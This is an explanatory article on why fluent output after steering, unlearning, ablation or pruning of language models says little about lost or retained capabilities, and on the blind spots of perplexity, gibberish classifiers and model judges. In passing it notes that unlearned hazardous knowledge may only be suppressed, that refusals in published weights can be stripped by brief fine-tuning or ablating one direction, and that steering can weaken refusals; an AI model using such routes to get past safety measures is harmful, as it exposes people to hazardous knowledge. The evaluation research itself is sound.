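# Fluent Output and Hidden Capability Loss After Steering, Unlearning and Ablation

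## Steering, unlearning and ablation, and why good prose proves little

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next word from a large body of text. Developers often want to change a model after training it, whether to remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, to stop it reproducing a copyrighted novel, or just to make it sound friendlier. The most direct solution would be to train a new model on different data, but Lizzo and Heck (2026), in their survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge this prohibitively expensive for models with billions of parameters. Researchers therefore intervene on the existing model. An intervention here means any deliberate change to a trained model's weights (the numbers learned in training) or its activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text). The common kinds are steering, unlearning and ablation.

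After steering, unlearning or ablation, a model usually remains fluent, meaning that it still writes grammatical, readable text. Fluency doesn't show that the intervention worked as intended, because a fluent model can have lost abilities that nobody meant to change or kept knowledge that the developer tried to remove.

### How a model produces text

A language model splits the text so far into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and picks one. It then appends that token to the text and repeats the process.

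Between input and output, each token position carries a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention heads read the streams of the current and earlier positions and add their results to the current one. Feed-forward layers (MLPs) read only the current position's stream and add their results to it. Nothing overwrites the stream, so any component can influence any later one, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses this to draw the model as a graph of connected parts. When a researcher switches one part off, the contributions of all the others still arrive, which is probably one reason a model with a missing part can still write a decent paragraph.

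### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model generates text:

$$h' = h + a\,v$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at some layer, $v$ is the steering vector and $a$ is the strength. The weights don't change, so a user can turn the effect up, down or off. To find $v$, researchers commonly run the model on pairs of texts that differ only in the behaviour of interest. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used pairs such as a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week, once with the impatient answer and once with the patient one. He subtracted the patient activations from the impatient ones and averaged the differences over 250 pairs. Adding the resulting vector shifts the model towards impatient answers. If the strength is too high, the text gets worse, and one explanation Braun considers is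 that the shifted activations are unlike any the later layers processed in training.

Ablation switches off part of a model. The part may be a block of weights, an attention head, a whole layer, or a single direction in the activations. For a direction, given by a vector $u$ of length one, the formula is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

which measures how much of $h$ lies along $u$ and subtracts exactly that much. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, $h = (3, 4)$, and $u = (1, 0)$. Ablating $u$ gives $(0, 4)$, whereas steering along $u$ with strength 2 gives $(5, 4)$. (In Llama 2-7B-Chat, the model Braun studied, the stream has 4,096 numbers.)

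Larger parts of a model can be switched off in more than one way, and the choice can matter. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, set a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the weights in a matrix to zero, and got broadly similar results when they substituted average values. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) compares silencing a unit, which removes its contribution, with overwriting its weights with random numbers, which makes it add noise to everything downstream.

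### Unlearning

Unlearning changes the weights, by further training or by editing them, so as to remove specified knowledge or skills. It starts from two bodies of data. The forget set holds the material whose influence should go, and the retain set holds material on which the model should stay as it was. Most methods that train the model then minimise a loss of the form

$$L = \alpha_f L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha_r L_{\text{retain}}$$

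where $L_{\text{forget}}$ falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, $L_{\text{retain}}$ rises as it drifts on the retain set, and the two weights $\alpha_f$ and $\alpha_r$ set the balance. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, offer a much-used example. They wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Their forget set for biosecurity was a collection of research papers, and their retain set was Wikitext, a body of general encyclopaedia text.

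In principle, the ideal result of unlearning is the retain-only model, which is trained from the start without the forget set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal of unlearning as behaving like that model. Training one is impractical at full size but feasible for small artificial tasks such as TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictitious authors, which the model sees only in a late round of training. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) draws on a distinction between removing the influence of particular documents and removing a concept or capability. A retain-only model is a good standard for the first task but less suitable for the second, because a model that never saw the forget set may have picked up the same knowledge elsewhere.

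Three methods come up again and again:

- Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, so that each step raises the model's prediction loss there.
- NPO (negative preference optimization) also lowers the probability of the forget-set answers, but compares it with the original model's probability and pushes less the further it has already fallen.
- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains the model so that forget-set text produces activations near a fixed random vector at a chosen layer, while retain-set text goes on producing roughly the activations it produced before.

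The difference between gradient ascent and NPO has a direct bearing on fluency. Gradient ascent minimises the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, the log-probability that the edited model gives to the forget-set answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. That quantity has no floor, so training never runs out of reasons to continue. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero and that it began to write gibberish. NPO minimises

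$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ is a setting. Differentiating shows that each example pulls on the weights with $2r^{\beta}/(1 + r^{\beta})$ times the force it has under gradient ascent. At the start $r = 1$ and the force is the same. With $\beta = 1$, once the probability has fallen to a tenth of its old value, the force is down to about 0.18. The model therefore moves away from its starting point much more slowly, and Zhang and colleagues report more sensible text.

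RMU is somewhere between unlearning and steering, since it trains the weights to push activations along a vector. In an early version, which Li and colleagues called CUT, the vector was the activations on a "novice" prompt minus those on a matching prompt like "You are an expert at" some topic. Random vectors have since become the usual choice, though *Beyond Forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes earlier arguments that a random target can make the model incoherent.

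More readable output helps whoever uses the model, but it also removes a warning sign, because readers notice gibberish at once.

### The tungsten example

In an invented example, a developer edits a model that had correctly given the chemical symbol of tungsten as W. The edited model writes, "The chemical symbol of tungsten is Tn." The sentence is grammatical and answers the question, and "Tn" looks like a plausible symbol for tungsten.

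The edit may have removed the fact from the model. It may have suppressed the fact, meaning that the model still has it but no longer shows it in ordinary use. Or it may have made the model worse at chemistry in general, and tungsten is only the element somebody happened to ask about. Any of these can produce the same seven words, so reading them more closely doesn't help. Further questions could, such as asking the model for the symbol for gold or having it pick tungsten's symbol from a list of four.

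Adding the case in which the text itself falls apart gives four outcomes.

| Outcome | Answer about tungsten | Other chemistry | The fact that tungsten is W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and capable | "Tn", or an admission of ignorance | As good as before | Gone, as intended |
| Fluent but damaged | "Tn" | Worse | Gone or still there |
| Broken text, ability intact | Garbled or empty | As good as before, if the test does not need prose | Still there |
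| Fluent, target still present underneath | "Tn", or a refusal | As good as before, or worse | Still there, and another method can bring it out |

For steering, and for ablation that does not aim to remove knowledge, "fluent and capable" means that abilities outside the target remain intact. The "fluent but damaged" row refers to collateral damage, the loss of abilities that the intervention was not meant to affect. Fluent degradation means that the text still reads well although the knowledge or skill behind it has become worse.

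Each of these failures has occurred in real experiments. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tried to remove the ability to write Perl code. They warn that an edited model can produce "plausible syntax long after its code stops running." When they edited many layers at once, the replies were instead cut off or empty. A model that returns nothing fails every test of Perl, but Proud and Fram note that such a failure does not prove that the skill was deleted. In a separate geography experiment, their edited models refused all 159 direct questions but usually picked the correct answer when it appeared in a list of candidates.

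A model can also fit more than one row of the table. Proud and Fram ran RMU on geography facts in 24 configurations, and every one exceeded their limits on collateral damage. In the eight that edited the deepest layer, the models still recognised every true answer that the researchers tested. In those eight, RMU had damaged other abilities without removing the facts it was meant to remove.

Scores on a forgetting test are ambiguous too. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that similar scores can come from a well-aimed change, almost no change, suppression or widespread damage.

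### Why the prose holds up

Fluent prose can hide an error partly because the error may take up very few tokens. In the tungsten sentence, it occupies only the last one or two, and the model can predict the ordinary English before them from grammar and the question. An edit can therefore ruin the fact and leave the rest of the sentence intact. Measures that average over all the tokens, such as perplexity, dilute the error in the same way.

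The training also favours fluent prose. If the retain set consists of encyclopaedia articles, then $L_{\text{retain}}$ rewards the model for processing them as before. Fluent general prose is close to what the method optimises for, so finding it afterwards is weak evidence about anything else. The results of Li and colleagues show this fairly clearly. After they applied CUT to Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, its accuracy on their biosecurity questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Its score on MT-Bench, which they used to measure conversational fluency, fell only from 7.33 to 7.20. Average accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, went from 58.5% to 57.0%. But accuracy dropped steeply on virology and computer security, the MMLU topics closest to the removed material, and the losses included introductory knowledge that no one had wanted to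 remove. The MT-Bench score and the MMLU average would not have revealed these losses.

A model that can no longer write has clearly been damaged, but fluent output is only weak evidence that a removal succeeded. Proud and Fram set two conditions for success. The loss on retained abilities must stay below a limit $\epsilon$, and performance on the target must stay below a limit $\tau$ in the worst case, across every question format and every attack within a fixed budget. Predicting general text well is only one of the retained abilities, and it is not part of the condition on the target.

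### Who needs to tell the outcomes apart

Developers who remove hazardous knowledge have the most at stake. As Li and colleagues present it, unlearning is appealing because a user who tricks the model into cooperating still gets nothing, since the knowledge is no longer there. That argument fails if the knowledge is only suppressed. The danger is greatest when the developer publishes the weights, because an attacker can then remove trained refusals with brief further training or by ablating a single direction. Collateral damage also hurts legitimate users, since much security knowledge serves defenders as well as attackers, and a model that gives a defender a fluent but wrong answer may be worse than one that declines.

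When researchers ablate a component to learn what it does and a skill disappears, the component may have carried that skill, or the ablation may have put the network into a state unlike any that occurred in training, causing something else to fail. Roll and colleagues therefore treat their ablations as stress tests, not as evidence of a component's normal function. An unremarkable result is no easier to interpret. In a model with 7 billion parameters, ablating a single layer produced none of the language symptoms on their checklist, which scores only the text. This doesn't show that the layer did nothing, because the checklist was not designed to detect lost facts or weaker algebra skills.

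People who use steered models often see only the output. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists side effects that earlier studies found well outside the intended target, including weaker task performance and changes in bias and in what the model refuses. Braun cites a case where steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. A company that steered its assistant to be more cheerful could read hundreds of friendly, well-written replies to ordinary customers without seeing that change.

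## What perplexity and gibberish detectors measure and miss

Nobody can read thousands of replies from every edited model, so researchers rely on automatic scores. Two that take little compute are perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text, and the score of a small classifier trained to spot gibberish. Both can detect when a model's writing has become incoherent, but neither measures whether an answer is true.

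### How averaging hides a loss

The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it in advance, in units called nats. A token with probability 1 costs nothing, and one with probability 0.135 costs 2 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 7.4 means the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

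Suppose a model has a mean loss of 2.0 nats on some test text, and an edit destroys knowledge that 3% of the tokens depend on. The loss on those tokens rises from 2 to 6 nats and nothing else changes. The new mean is $2.0 + 0.03 \times 4 = 2.12$ nats, so perplexity rises from 7.4 to 8.3. But the probability of each correct token in the affected 3% falls from 0.135 to 0.0025, a factor of about 55. In general, if the loss rises by $\Delta$ nats on a fraction $f$ of the tokens, the probabilities of those tokens fall by a factor of $e^{\Delta}$, while perplexity rises only by a factor of $e^{f\Delta}$.

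Perplexity would also rise to 8.3 if every token in the text became about 11% less likely, so the score doesn't distinguish a model that has lost a subject from one that is slightly worse at everything. Perplexity can even stay at 7.4 after a model loses a subject, if further training on the retain set lowers the loss on the other 97% of tokens by 0.124 nats each, which exactly offsets the increase on the affected tokens. This could realistically happen when the retain set and the test text come from the same source, such as Wikitext.

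The dilution disappears if researchers average only over the tokens that carry the knowledge. In the example, perplexity on those tokens would rise from 7.4 to 403. But researchers must know in advance which tokens matter, which is easy for the knowledge an edit targets and hard for knowledge it damages unintentionally.

A drop much smaller than 55-fold can also make an answer wrong. Suppose the correct token has probability 0.6, the next most likely token has 0.3, and an edit swaps them. A model that always picks the most likely token now gives the wrong answer, though the loss on the correct token rises by only 0.69 nats. If this happened to 3% of the tokens, perplexity would rise from 7.4 to about 7.5. Similarly, one wrong token among hundreds can stop a program from running.

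Even without dilution, a small, uniform deterioration can ruin tasks that need a long chain of correct steps while barely raising perplexity. When a model scores a fixed text, it receives the correct preceding words at every step, but when it writes an answer, it has to continue from its own mistakes. Suppose the chance of getting each step of a ten-step calculation right falls from 97% to 90%. The chance of getting all ten right then falls from 74% to 35%. Yet the loss per step rises by less than 0.08 nats, and if every token in the test text suffered the same rise, perplexity would go up by only 8%.

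### Two measures with the same name

Researchers use "perplexity" for two different measurements. In the first, used in the examples above, the edited model scores held-out text, meaning human-written text that the model did not train on. This measures how well the edited model still predicts ordinary writing.

In the second, the edited model writes some text and the original model scores it, which measures how typical the text is for the original model. This is appealing because it tests what the edited model actually produces. But low perplexity doesn't guarantee good writing, since the most predictable text is often bland or repetitive.

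In an extreme case, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, applied gradient ascent to a small Llama model until it answered a question about a fictitious author's parents by repeating the word "always". They did not score this reply with the original model, but invented numbers show how its perplexity could be low. Suppose the original model's loss on the word is 10 nats the first time, 2 nats for each of the next four, and 0.05 nats for each of the remaining 95, when the pattern is obvious. The mean is 0.23 nats and the perplexity is about 1.3, far lower than most human prose would get.

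Milder forms of the same problem are harder to notice. The original model would give a fairly high probability to every word in "Tungsten is a metal with many industrial uses", but a specific, correct answer may contain a date or a rare name that it gives a lower probability. An edited model that has become vague can therefore score better. The measure can also penalise intended changes. If a researcher steers a model into a pirate persona, the original model will give the pirate talk a low probability even when every fact in it is right.

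The second version may do better on short false statements. If the original model reliably gives W as the symbol for tungsten, it will assign "Tn" a low probability, which may noticeably raise the perplexity of a ten-token sentence. In a reply of several hundred tokens, averaging makes the increase too small to notice.

A result such as "perplexity rose by 5%" therefore means little unless the researcher also states which model scored the text and who or what wrote it.

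### Early evidence from compressed models

The best evidence on what held-out perplexity misses comes from work on compression, which makes models cheaper to run. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, and quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Pruning is much like the weight ablations described earlier, except that it aims to preserve all of the model's abilities. This makes it a convenient test, because any loss of ability is unintended.

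By 2023, several groups had reported that they could remove 50–60% of a model's weights with almost no rise in perplexity. *Compressing LLMs* (Jaiswal, Gan et al., 2023) tested that claim with a collection of tasks called LLM-KICK. It worked mainly with Vicuna, a family of chat models, and compared three ways of choosing which weights to remove. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda also accounts for the size of the activations passing through each weight. SparseGPT chooses weights by estimating how much each removal will disturb a layer's output, and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

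They report no significant change in perplexity up to a sparsity (the share of weights set to zero) of about 45–60%. The pattern was different for accuracy on FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions that the model must answer from memory. Vicuna-7B had the following accuracy:

| Sparsity | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.4% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| 10% | 61.7% | 63.8% | 63.3% |
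| 20% | 66.5% | 62.4% | 65.2% |
| 30% | 60.8% | 58.5% | 61.2% |
| 40% | 42.1% | 55.5% | 58.2% |
| 50% | 14.0% | 42.9% | 44.7% |

At 50% sparsity, the two more careful methods had lost about a third of the original accuracy. Jaiswal and colleagues put the start of the damage much earlier, at 25–30%, because they required a model to stay within 5% of its original score, or about 3.3 points here. The score for magnitude pruning rises by nearly 5 points between 10% and 20% sparsity, when more pruning should lower it, so the exact point at which damage begins is uncertain. The fall at 50% is far too large to be such noise.

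Jaiswal and colleagues describe the pruned models' text as fluent, consistent and coherent even where it was factually wrong. When they put relevant documents in the prompt, so that the model only had to find the answer, Vicuna-7B stayed within the 5% tolerance up to about 40% sparsity, and Vicuna-13B up to about 50%. These results suggest that the text stayed fluent because pruning damaged the recall of stored facts more than the ability to process text. General perplexity depends heavily on the ability to process text.

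Some of the apparent loss may also have been a failure to use capabilities that remained. On the MMLU exam, two or three worked examples in the prompt made little difference to the original model but helped heavily pruned ones considerably.

LLM-KICK's results are now dated, since they cover models from 2023, and pruning does not always leave perplexity nearly unchanged. In *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, Kodathala and Vunnam (2026) pruned the newer Qwen3-8B by zeroing exactly four weights in every group of eight. Its Wikitext perplexity rose from 9.7 to 60.7 and its FreebaseQA accuracy fell from 50.6% to 1.3%, so a perplexity check would have caught the damage.

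Their own method was gentler. A second language model chose which layers to prune, step by step, and the program undid any step that raised perplexity by more than 15%. It accepted 19 of 21 steps on Qwen3-8B. The final model's FreebaseQA accuracy had fallen by half, to 25.2%. Its perplexity had risen by 34% on the 32 text samples used for monitoring, but had roughly doubled on the full Wikitext test set. So the limit on each step did not prevent a large cumulative loss, and how much perplexity rose depended on which text the researchers measured.

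With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the same method raised perplexity from 13.6 to 39.4 and cut FreebaseQA accuracy from 32.4% to 2.1%. The most damaging pattern that Kodathala and Vunnam tried raised perplexity further, to 320, but factual accuracy was already so low that it could hardly fall any more. Perplexity rose in all these cases, but the size of the rise was a poor guide to how much knowledge was lost.

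### When perplexity ranks one skill correctly and another wrongly

Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, examined what perplexity misses when some skills are damaged more than others. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B in six ways and tested it on ten financial tasks. Six are classification tasks, in which the model chooses a label, such as whether a sentence about a company is positive. The other four are question-answering tasks, most of which involve finding numbers in reports and calculating with them. The table gives perplexity on Wikitext and the average drop in score, in points, from the uncompressed model. The classification average excludes stock-movement prediction, where every model scored close to chance.

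| Model | Perplexity | Classification loss | Numerical question-answering loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 7.22 | (score 65.4) | (score 62.7) |
| SmoothQuant (quantised) | 7.33 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ (quantised) | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ (quantised) | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| RTN (quantised) | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT (pruned) | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda (pruned) | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

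Perplexity works fairly well as a rough ranking of the six compressed models. Ranking them by perplexity gives the same order as ranking them by classification score. On numerical questions, only GPTQ is out of place, with the second-best perplexity but the fourth-best score. The two pruned models have the worst perplexity and the worst scores on both kinds of task.

Perplexity was worse at measuring how much capability was lost. GPTQ raised perplexity by less than 4%, which most people would treat as harmless. But the same model's accuracy fell from 43.9% to 36.9% on FinQA, a test of multi-step calculations from financial reports.

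GPTQ decides how to round the weights using a small sample of text, called calibration data. In this comparison, both that sample and the text for measuring perplexity came from Wikitext, which may have made GPTQ's perplexity look better. RTN, which rounds each weight without calibration data, had clearly worse perplexity than GPTQ, but its performance on numerical questions fell slightly less.

Pruning with Wanda more than doubled perplexity, which signaled damage but didn't show which skills were most affected. The average classification score fell from 65.4 to 46.5, while the average on numerical questions fell from 62.7 to 21.9. On FinQA, the pruned model got only 6.7% right.

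Part of this contrast probably comes from how Ye and colleagues scored the tasks. For classification, they compared the probabilities of the possible labels, so the model did not have to write anything. The numerical questions required a whole solution, in which errors can compound. Even a model that guesses also gets some labels right, which limits how far the classification score can fall. The gap between 46.5 and 21.9 therefore overstates how selective the damage was, though people who need the calculations still lose them.

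The pattern also appeared in other models. On Qwen3-8B, SparseGPT lowered scores by 3.5 points on classification and 21.5 on numerical questions, an even sharper split than on Llama. On the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, scores fell by 1.0 and 5.3 points.

Ye and colleagues then repeated the compression without retraining, using financial tasks instead of Wikitext as calibration data. This recovered 8.6 of the 18.3 points that the SparseGPT version of Llama-3.1-8B had lost on numerical questions. On two of the numerical tests, for GPTQ and SparseGPT together, the new data fixed 53% of the mistakes that compression had introduced, but only 16% of those that the uncompressed model also made. So the earlier losses came mostly from the particular way the models were compressed, and a developer who had looked only at perplexity would have had no reason to try a different one.

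### How a gibberish classifier scores unlearned models

Unlearning researchers have a particular reason to check for gibberish, because many tests of forgetting give it good scores. The "always always" reply scored 0.00 on all three of the usual measures of how much the model remembers, which counts as perfect forgetting. Unless researchers also check the quality of the writing, a broken model can rank first on these tests.

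*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) is a framework that combines many unlearning methods and tests in one codebase, including a check for gibberish. The edited model answers questions related to the forget set, and a ready-made classifier predicts whether its replies resemble gibberish. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues call the result forget fluency.

The classifier is a small language model with 67 million parameters. According to its description on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, its purpose is to filter nonsense that users type into chatbots. It sorts English text into four classes:

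- Noise consists of strings that aren't words.
- Word salad consists of real words that mean nothing together.
- Mild gibberish has errors of grammar or word sense that spoil the meaning, as in "Madhur study in a teacher".
- Clean text forms a complete and meaningful sentence on its own, such as "I love this website".

The description gives an accuracy of 97% on validation data. That figure measures how well the classifier separates these four classes, none of which concerns truth. "The chemical symbol of tungsten is Tn" is a complete, meaningful sentence, so under these definitions it belongs in the clean class along with the correct answer. A fluent reply to a different question also belongs there, because the classifier takes a single text as input and doesn't compare it with anything else. The clean class also includes a polite refusal and a perfect recitation of the forget set.

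The score affects the final ranking through a harmonic mean. Dorna and colleagues first compute TOFU's "model utility", which combines nine scores for questions about the retained fictitious authors, real authors and general facts. They divide this and the fluency score by the values for the model before unlearning, so that both run from 0 to 1, and combine them:

$$U = \frac{2\,M F}{M + F}$$

where $M$ is the scaled model utility and $F$ is the scaled fluency. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers when that number is very low. If $M = 0.9$ but the replies are nearly all gibberish, with $F = 0.05$, then $U$ is only 0.09. A collapsed model can't hide behind good scores elsewhere.

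The formula penalizes a fluent but damaged model less. If the model is perfectly fluent ($F = 1$) but has lost 40% of its utility ($M = 0.6$), then $U = 0.75$, which is only a 25% loss.

*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests a range of methods for removing 5% of the TOFU authors from a model. On Llama-2-7B, combining gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set reduced fluency from 0.86 to 0.23 and utility from 0.63 to 0.36. In this case, the drop in the gibberish score was a clear and correct sign of lost capability.

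DPO, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, slightly raised the fluency of Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.852 to 0.876, while utility fell 12%, from 0.628 to 0.553. With fluency capped at 1, the formula above gives $U = 0.94$, a drop of only 6% in the combined score.

Fluency was also a poor guide to forgetting. After Zhai and colleagues applied plain gradient ascent to Llama-3.1-8B, the model scored 0.82 for fluency but still correctly predicted 83% of the tokens in the answers it was supposed to forget. With NPO, fluency was similar at 0.85, but the model correctly predicted only 68% of those tokens, close to the 62% for a retain-only model.

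The wider ranking can also favour damaged models. Dorna and colleagues scored forgetting, utility and privacy, where privacy measures how closely the edited model resembles a retain-only model under attacks that try to detect its training data. The same combination of gradient ascent and retain-set training came last of eight methods on all three measures, but first when they left privacy out, with 0.97 for forgetting and 0.79 for utility. The retain-only model scored only 0.31 for forgetting, because a model that never saw the forget set can still guess some of the words. The combination had therefore gone far past the intended result, yet it still ranked first with a utility score that included fluency.

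### Repetition and total collapse

Counting repeated words is even simpler than running a classifier. One common measure divides the number of different words, or of different short word sequences, by the total. The word "always" repeated a hundred times scores 0.01. This measure catches repetitive loops, which can have low perplexity under the original model.

Jaiswal and colleagues counted the distinct tokens in replies to 80 prompts and found that pruned models wrote more repetitive text. Ye and colleagues recorded how often a model reached the limit of 2,048 tokens without finishing its answer. The uncompressed models typically did so on fewer than 4% of questions, and the most damaged pruned model on about 45%. The unfinished answers contained repeated or wandering reasoning with no conclusion, so a higher limit would not have helped. Perplexity on a fixed text does not detect this kind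 of failure because the model never has to end an answer itself.

Repetition counts need careful interpretation because longer replies repeat more words than short ones, and lists of instructions repeat more than stories. Like the classifier, they can also miss false statements, since a false sentence need not repeat anything.

All these tools are good at catching total collapse, and they do it with few resources. Held-out perplexity needs no questions or answer key, and the classifier can run on modest hardware. This matters because unlearning methods are sensitive to their settings, and researchers try many. Dorna and colleagues allowed 27 trials for each of eight methods, for a total of 216 edited models. Running a long test on a model that can only write "always" would be wasteful.

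## What language-model judges of fluency and coherence measure and miss

A gibberish classifier receives only the text, so it can't detect that the text answers the wrong question. A language-model judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's output, can also be given the question and grading criteria in plain English. This makes judges much more flexible than perplexity or a classifier. But the usual prompts for fluency and coherence leave out truth, in most cases deliberately, so a high score is weak evidence that an edited model has kept its knowledge.

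### How AxBench grades a steered answer

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for comparing ways to make a model bring a chosen concept into its answers, whatever the question. They steer a model towards the concept, give it ordinary instructions, and let it write up to 128 tokens. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then grades each answer under three separate prompts, each time writing a short explanation before giving a grade of 0, 1 or 2.

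| Grade | What the judge receives | What it should grade | What it should disregard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | The concept and the answer | How fully and naturally the answer includes the concept | Grammar, logical coherence |
| Instruction | The instruction and the answer | Whether the answer is on the same topic | Grammar, coherence, informativeness |
| Fluency | The answer only | Natural phrasing, grammar, repetition | Completeness, relevance, informativeness |

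Wu and colleagues first tried grading everything with a single prompt, but the judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction. They added the fluency grade because a model could otherwise score well by producing disconnected words related to the concept and the instruction.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

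where $c$, $i$ and $f$ are the grades for concept, instruction and fluency, and $S$ is 0 if any of them is 0. Grades of 2, 2 and 2 give 2.0. Grades of 2, 1 and 2 give $3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5$, and the result is the same whichever grade is the 1.

Suppose a researcher steers a model towards the sea and asks for the chemical symbol of tungsten. The model writes, "Like a lighthouse above calm water, the symbol Tn marks tungsten's place in the periodic table." The sentence includes the sea, stays on topic and reads well, so it can receive the full 2.0. Replacing "Tn" with the correct "W" would not raise the score, because none of the three prompts covers factual accuracy. A more capable judge with the same prompts would also score the two answers equally, unless it departed from its instructions and penalised the error.

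### Why a good overall score can go with a bad answer

Wu and colleagues print several graded answers to a request to explain natural selection, where the target concept was positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. The table below includes answers from one prompted model and three steering methods. Its last column shows the result of applying the formula to the printed grades.

| Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Overall |
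|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted: a cheerful explanation using birds' beaks | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Steered: a report on natural selection as a successful event with happy "attendees" | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Steered weakly: a sensible explanation that starts with variation and mutation | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Steered too strongly: a jumble of words | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The judge correctly gave the jumble a 0 for fluency. But the report about attendees, which would teach a reader nothing about evolution, got full marks for fluency and an overall score not far below the real explanation's. The sensible explanation scored 0 because it lacked the concept. That is reasonable for measuring steering, but it means the overall score doesn't measure ability.

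In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) ran the AxBench test with a different judge, Qwen-2.5-32B. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.16 without steering and 0.78 with their steering method. The unsteered model scored low because it rarely mentioned the concept, so the higher score is not evidence that steering made the model more knowledgeable.

The individual grades are somewhat more informative. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering steadily lowered the instruction grade for every method, and they took this to mean that large steering vectors harm capabilities. But an unchanged instruction grade doesn't show that capabilities are intact, because a wrong answer can still be on topic.

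The omission also affects which interventions researchers choose. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, picked the one with the best overall score on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half. If two strengths give equally fluent and relevant text but one produces more false statements, this procedure does not favor the more accurate one. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) used judges earlier, to assess example answers for training steering modules that imitate the effect of a prompt. One judge assessed the desired trait and another assessed coherence. If neither judge checks facts, fluent errors can enter the training data.

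*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses Mistral-Small-3.1-24B to give answers only two grades, one for the concept and one for quality, which covers fluency, coherence and readability together. A drop in the quality grade could mean clumsy grammar or a confused argument, and researchers would have to read the answers to find out which.

### A coherence prompt that contradicts itself

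Coherence is a broader standard than fluency. It covers whether the ideas in a text connect and bear on the question, so the judge needs the question as well as the answer. One influential prompt comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), in which Chen, Arditi and colleagues steered models towards traits such as sycophancy and malice. The judge receives a question and an answer and returns a score from 0 to 100, where 0 means that the text makes no sense and 50 means that the model is rambling.

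In the judge's prompt, a perfect score requires an answer that "contains no hallucinations or other signs of confusion". But the prompt also instructs the judge not to consider correctness, since "an answer that is completely incorrect could still score 100". Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) reused this prompt in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* and later pointed out the contradiction.

The two instructions can conflict on a sentence such as "The chemical symbol of tungsten is Tn." Under the second, it deserves 100 because it is clear and answers the question, but under the first it deserves less if a made-up symbol counts as a hallucination. A judge could resolve this by taking "hallucinations" to mean only signs of confusion, but a researcher can't know whether it did so every time. A drop in score from 95 to 80 could therefore come from muddled writing or from invented facts.

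The problem is worse when the trait under study is hallucination. Razdan and Balamurugan asked models about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus and the side effects of the drug Neuroflexin, neither of which exists. A model that confidently answers with invented details should score high on hallucination. If the coherence judge also penalises the invention, the two scores partly measure the same thing, and steering that makes the model invent more will seem to damage its writing.

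In October 2026, Razdan and Balamurugan published a corrected prompt that has the judge check for readable grammar, connected ideas and a consistent train of thought. Under this prompt, an answer "can contain false or fabricated claims and still be coherent", but contradictions within the answer, disconnected sentences and incoherent repetition still lower the score. The judge should treat a refusal like any other text.

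They used the new prompt to rescore 960 saved answers from three steered models. The judge gave 872 of them, or 91%, a perfect 100. All 80 of Qwen2.5-7B's answers in the hallucination test got 100, so those scores don't show how many of its claims were invented. The scores also don't distinguish a good explanation from an excellent one. Razdan and Balamurugan compared two versions of their steering method, and in seven of twelve comparisons the difference in coherence scores was exactly zero because every answer had the top score. They warn against reading those zeros as proof of equal quality.

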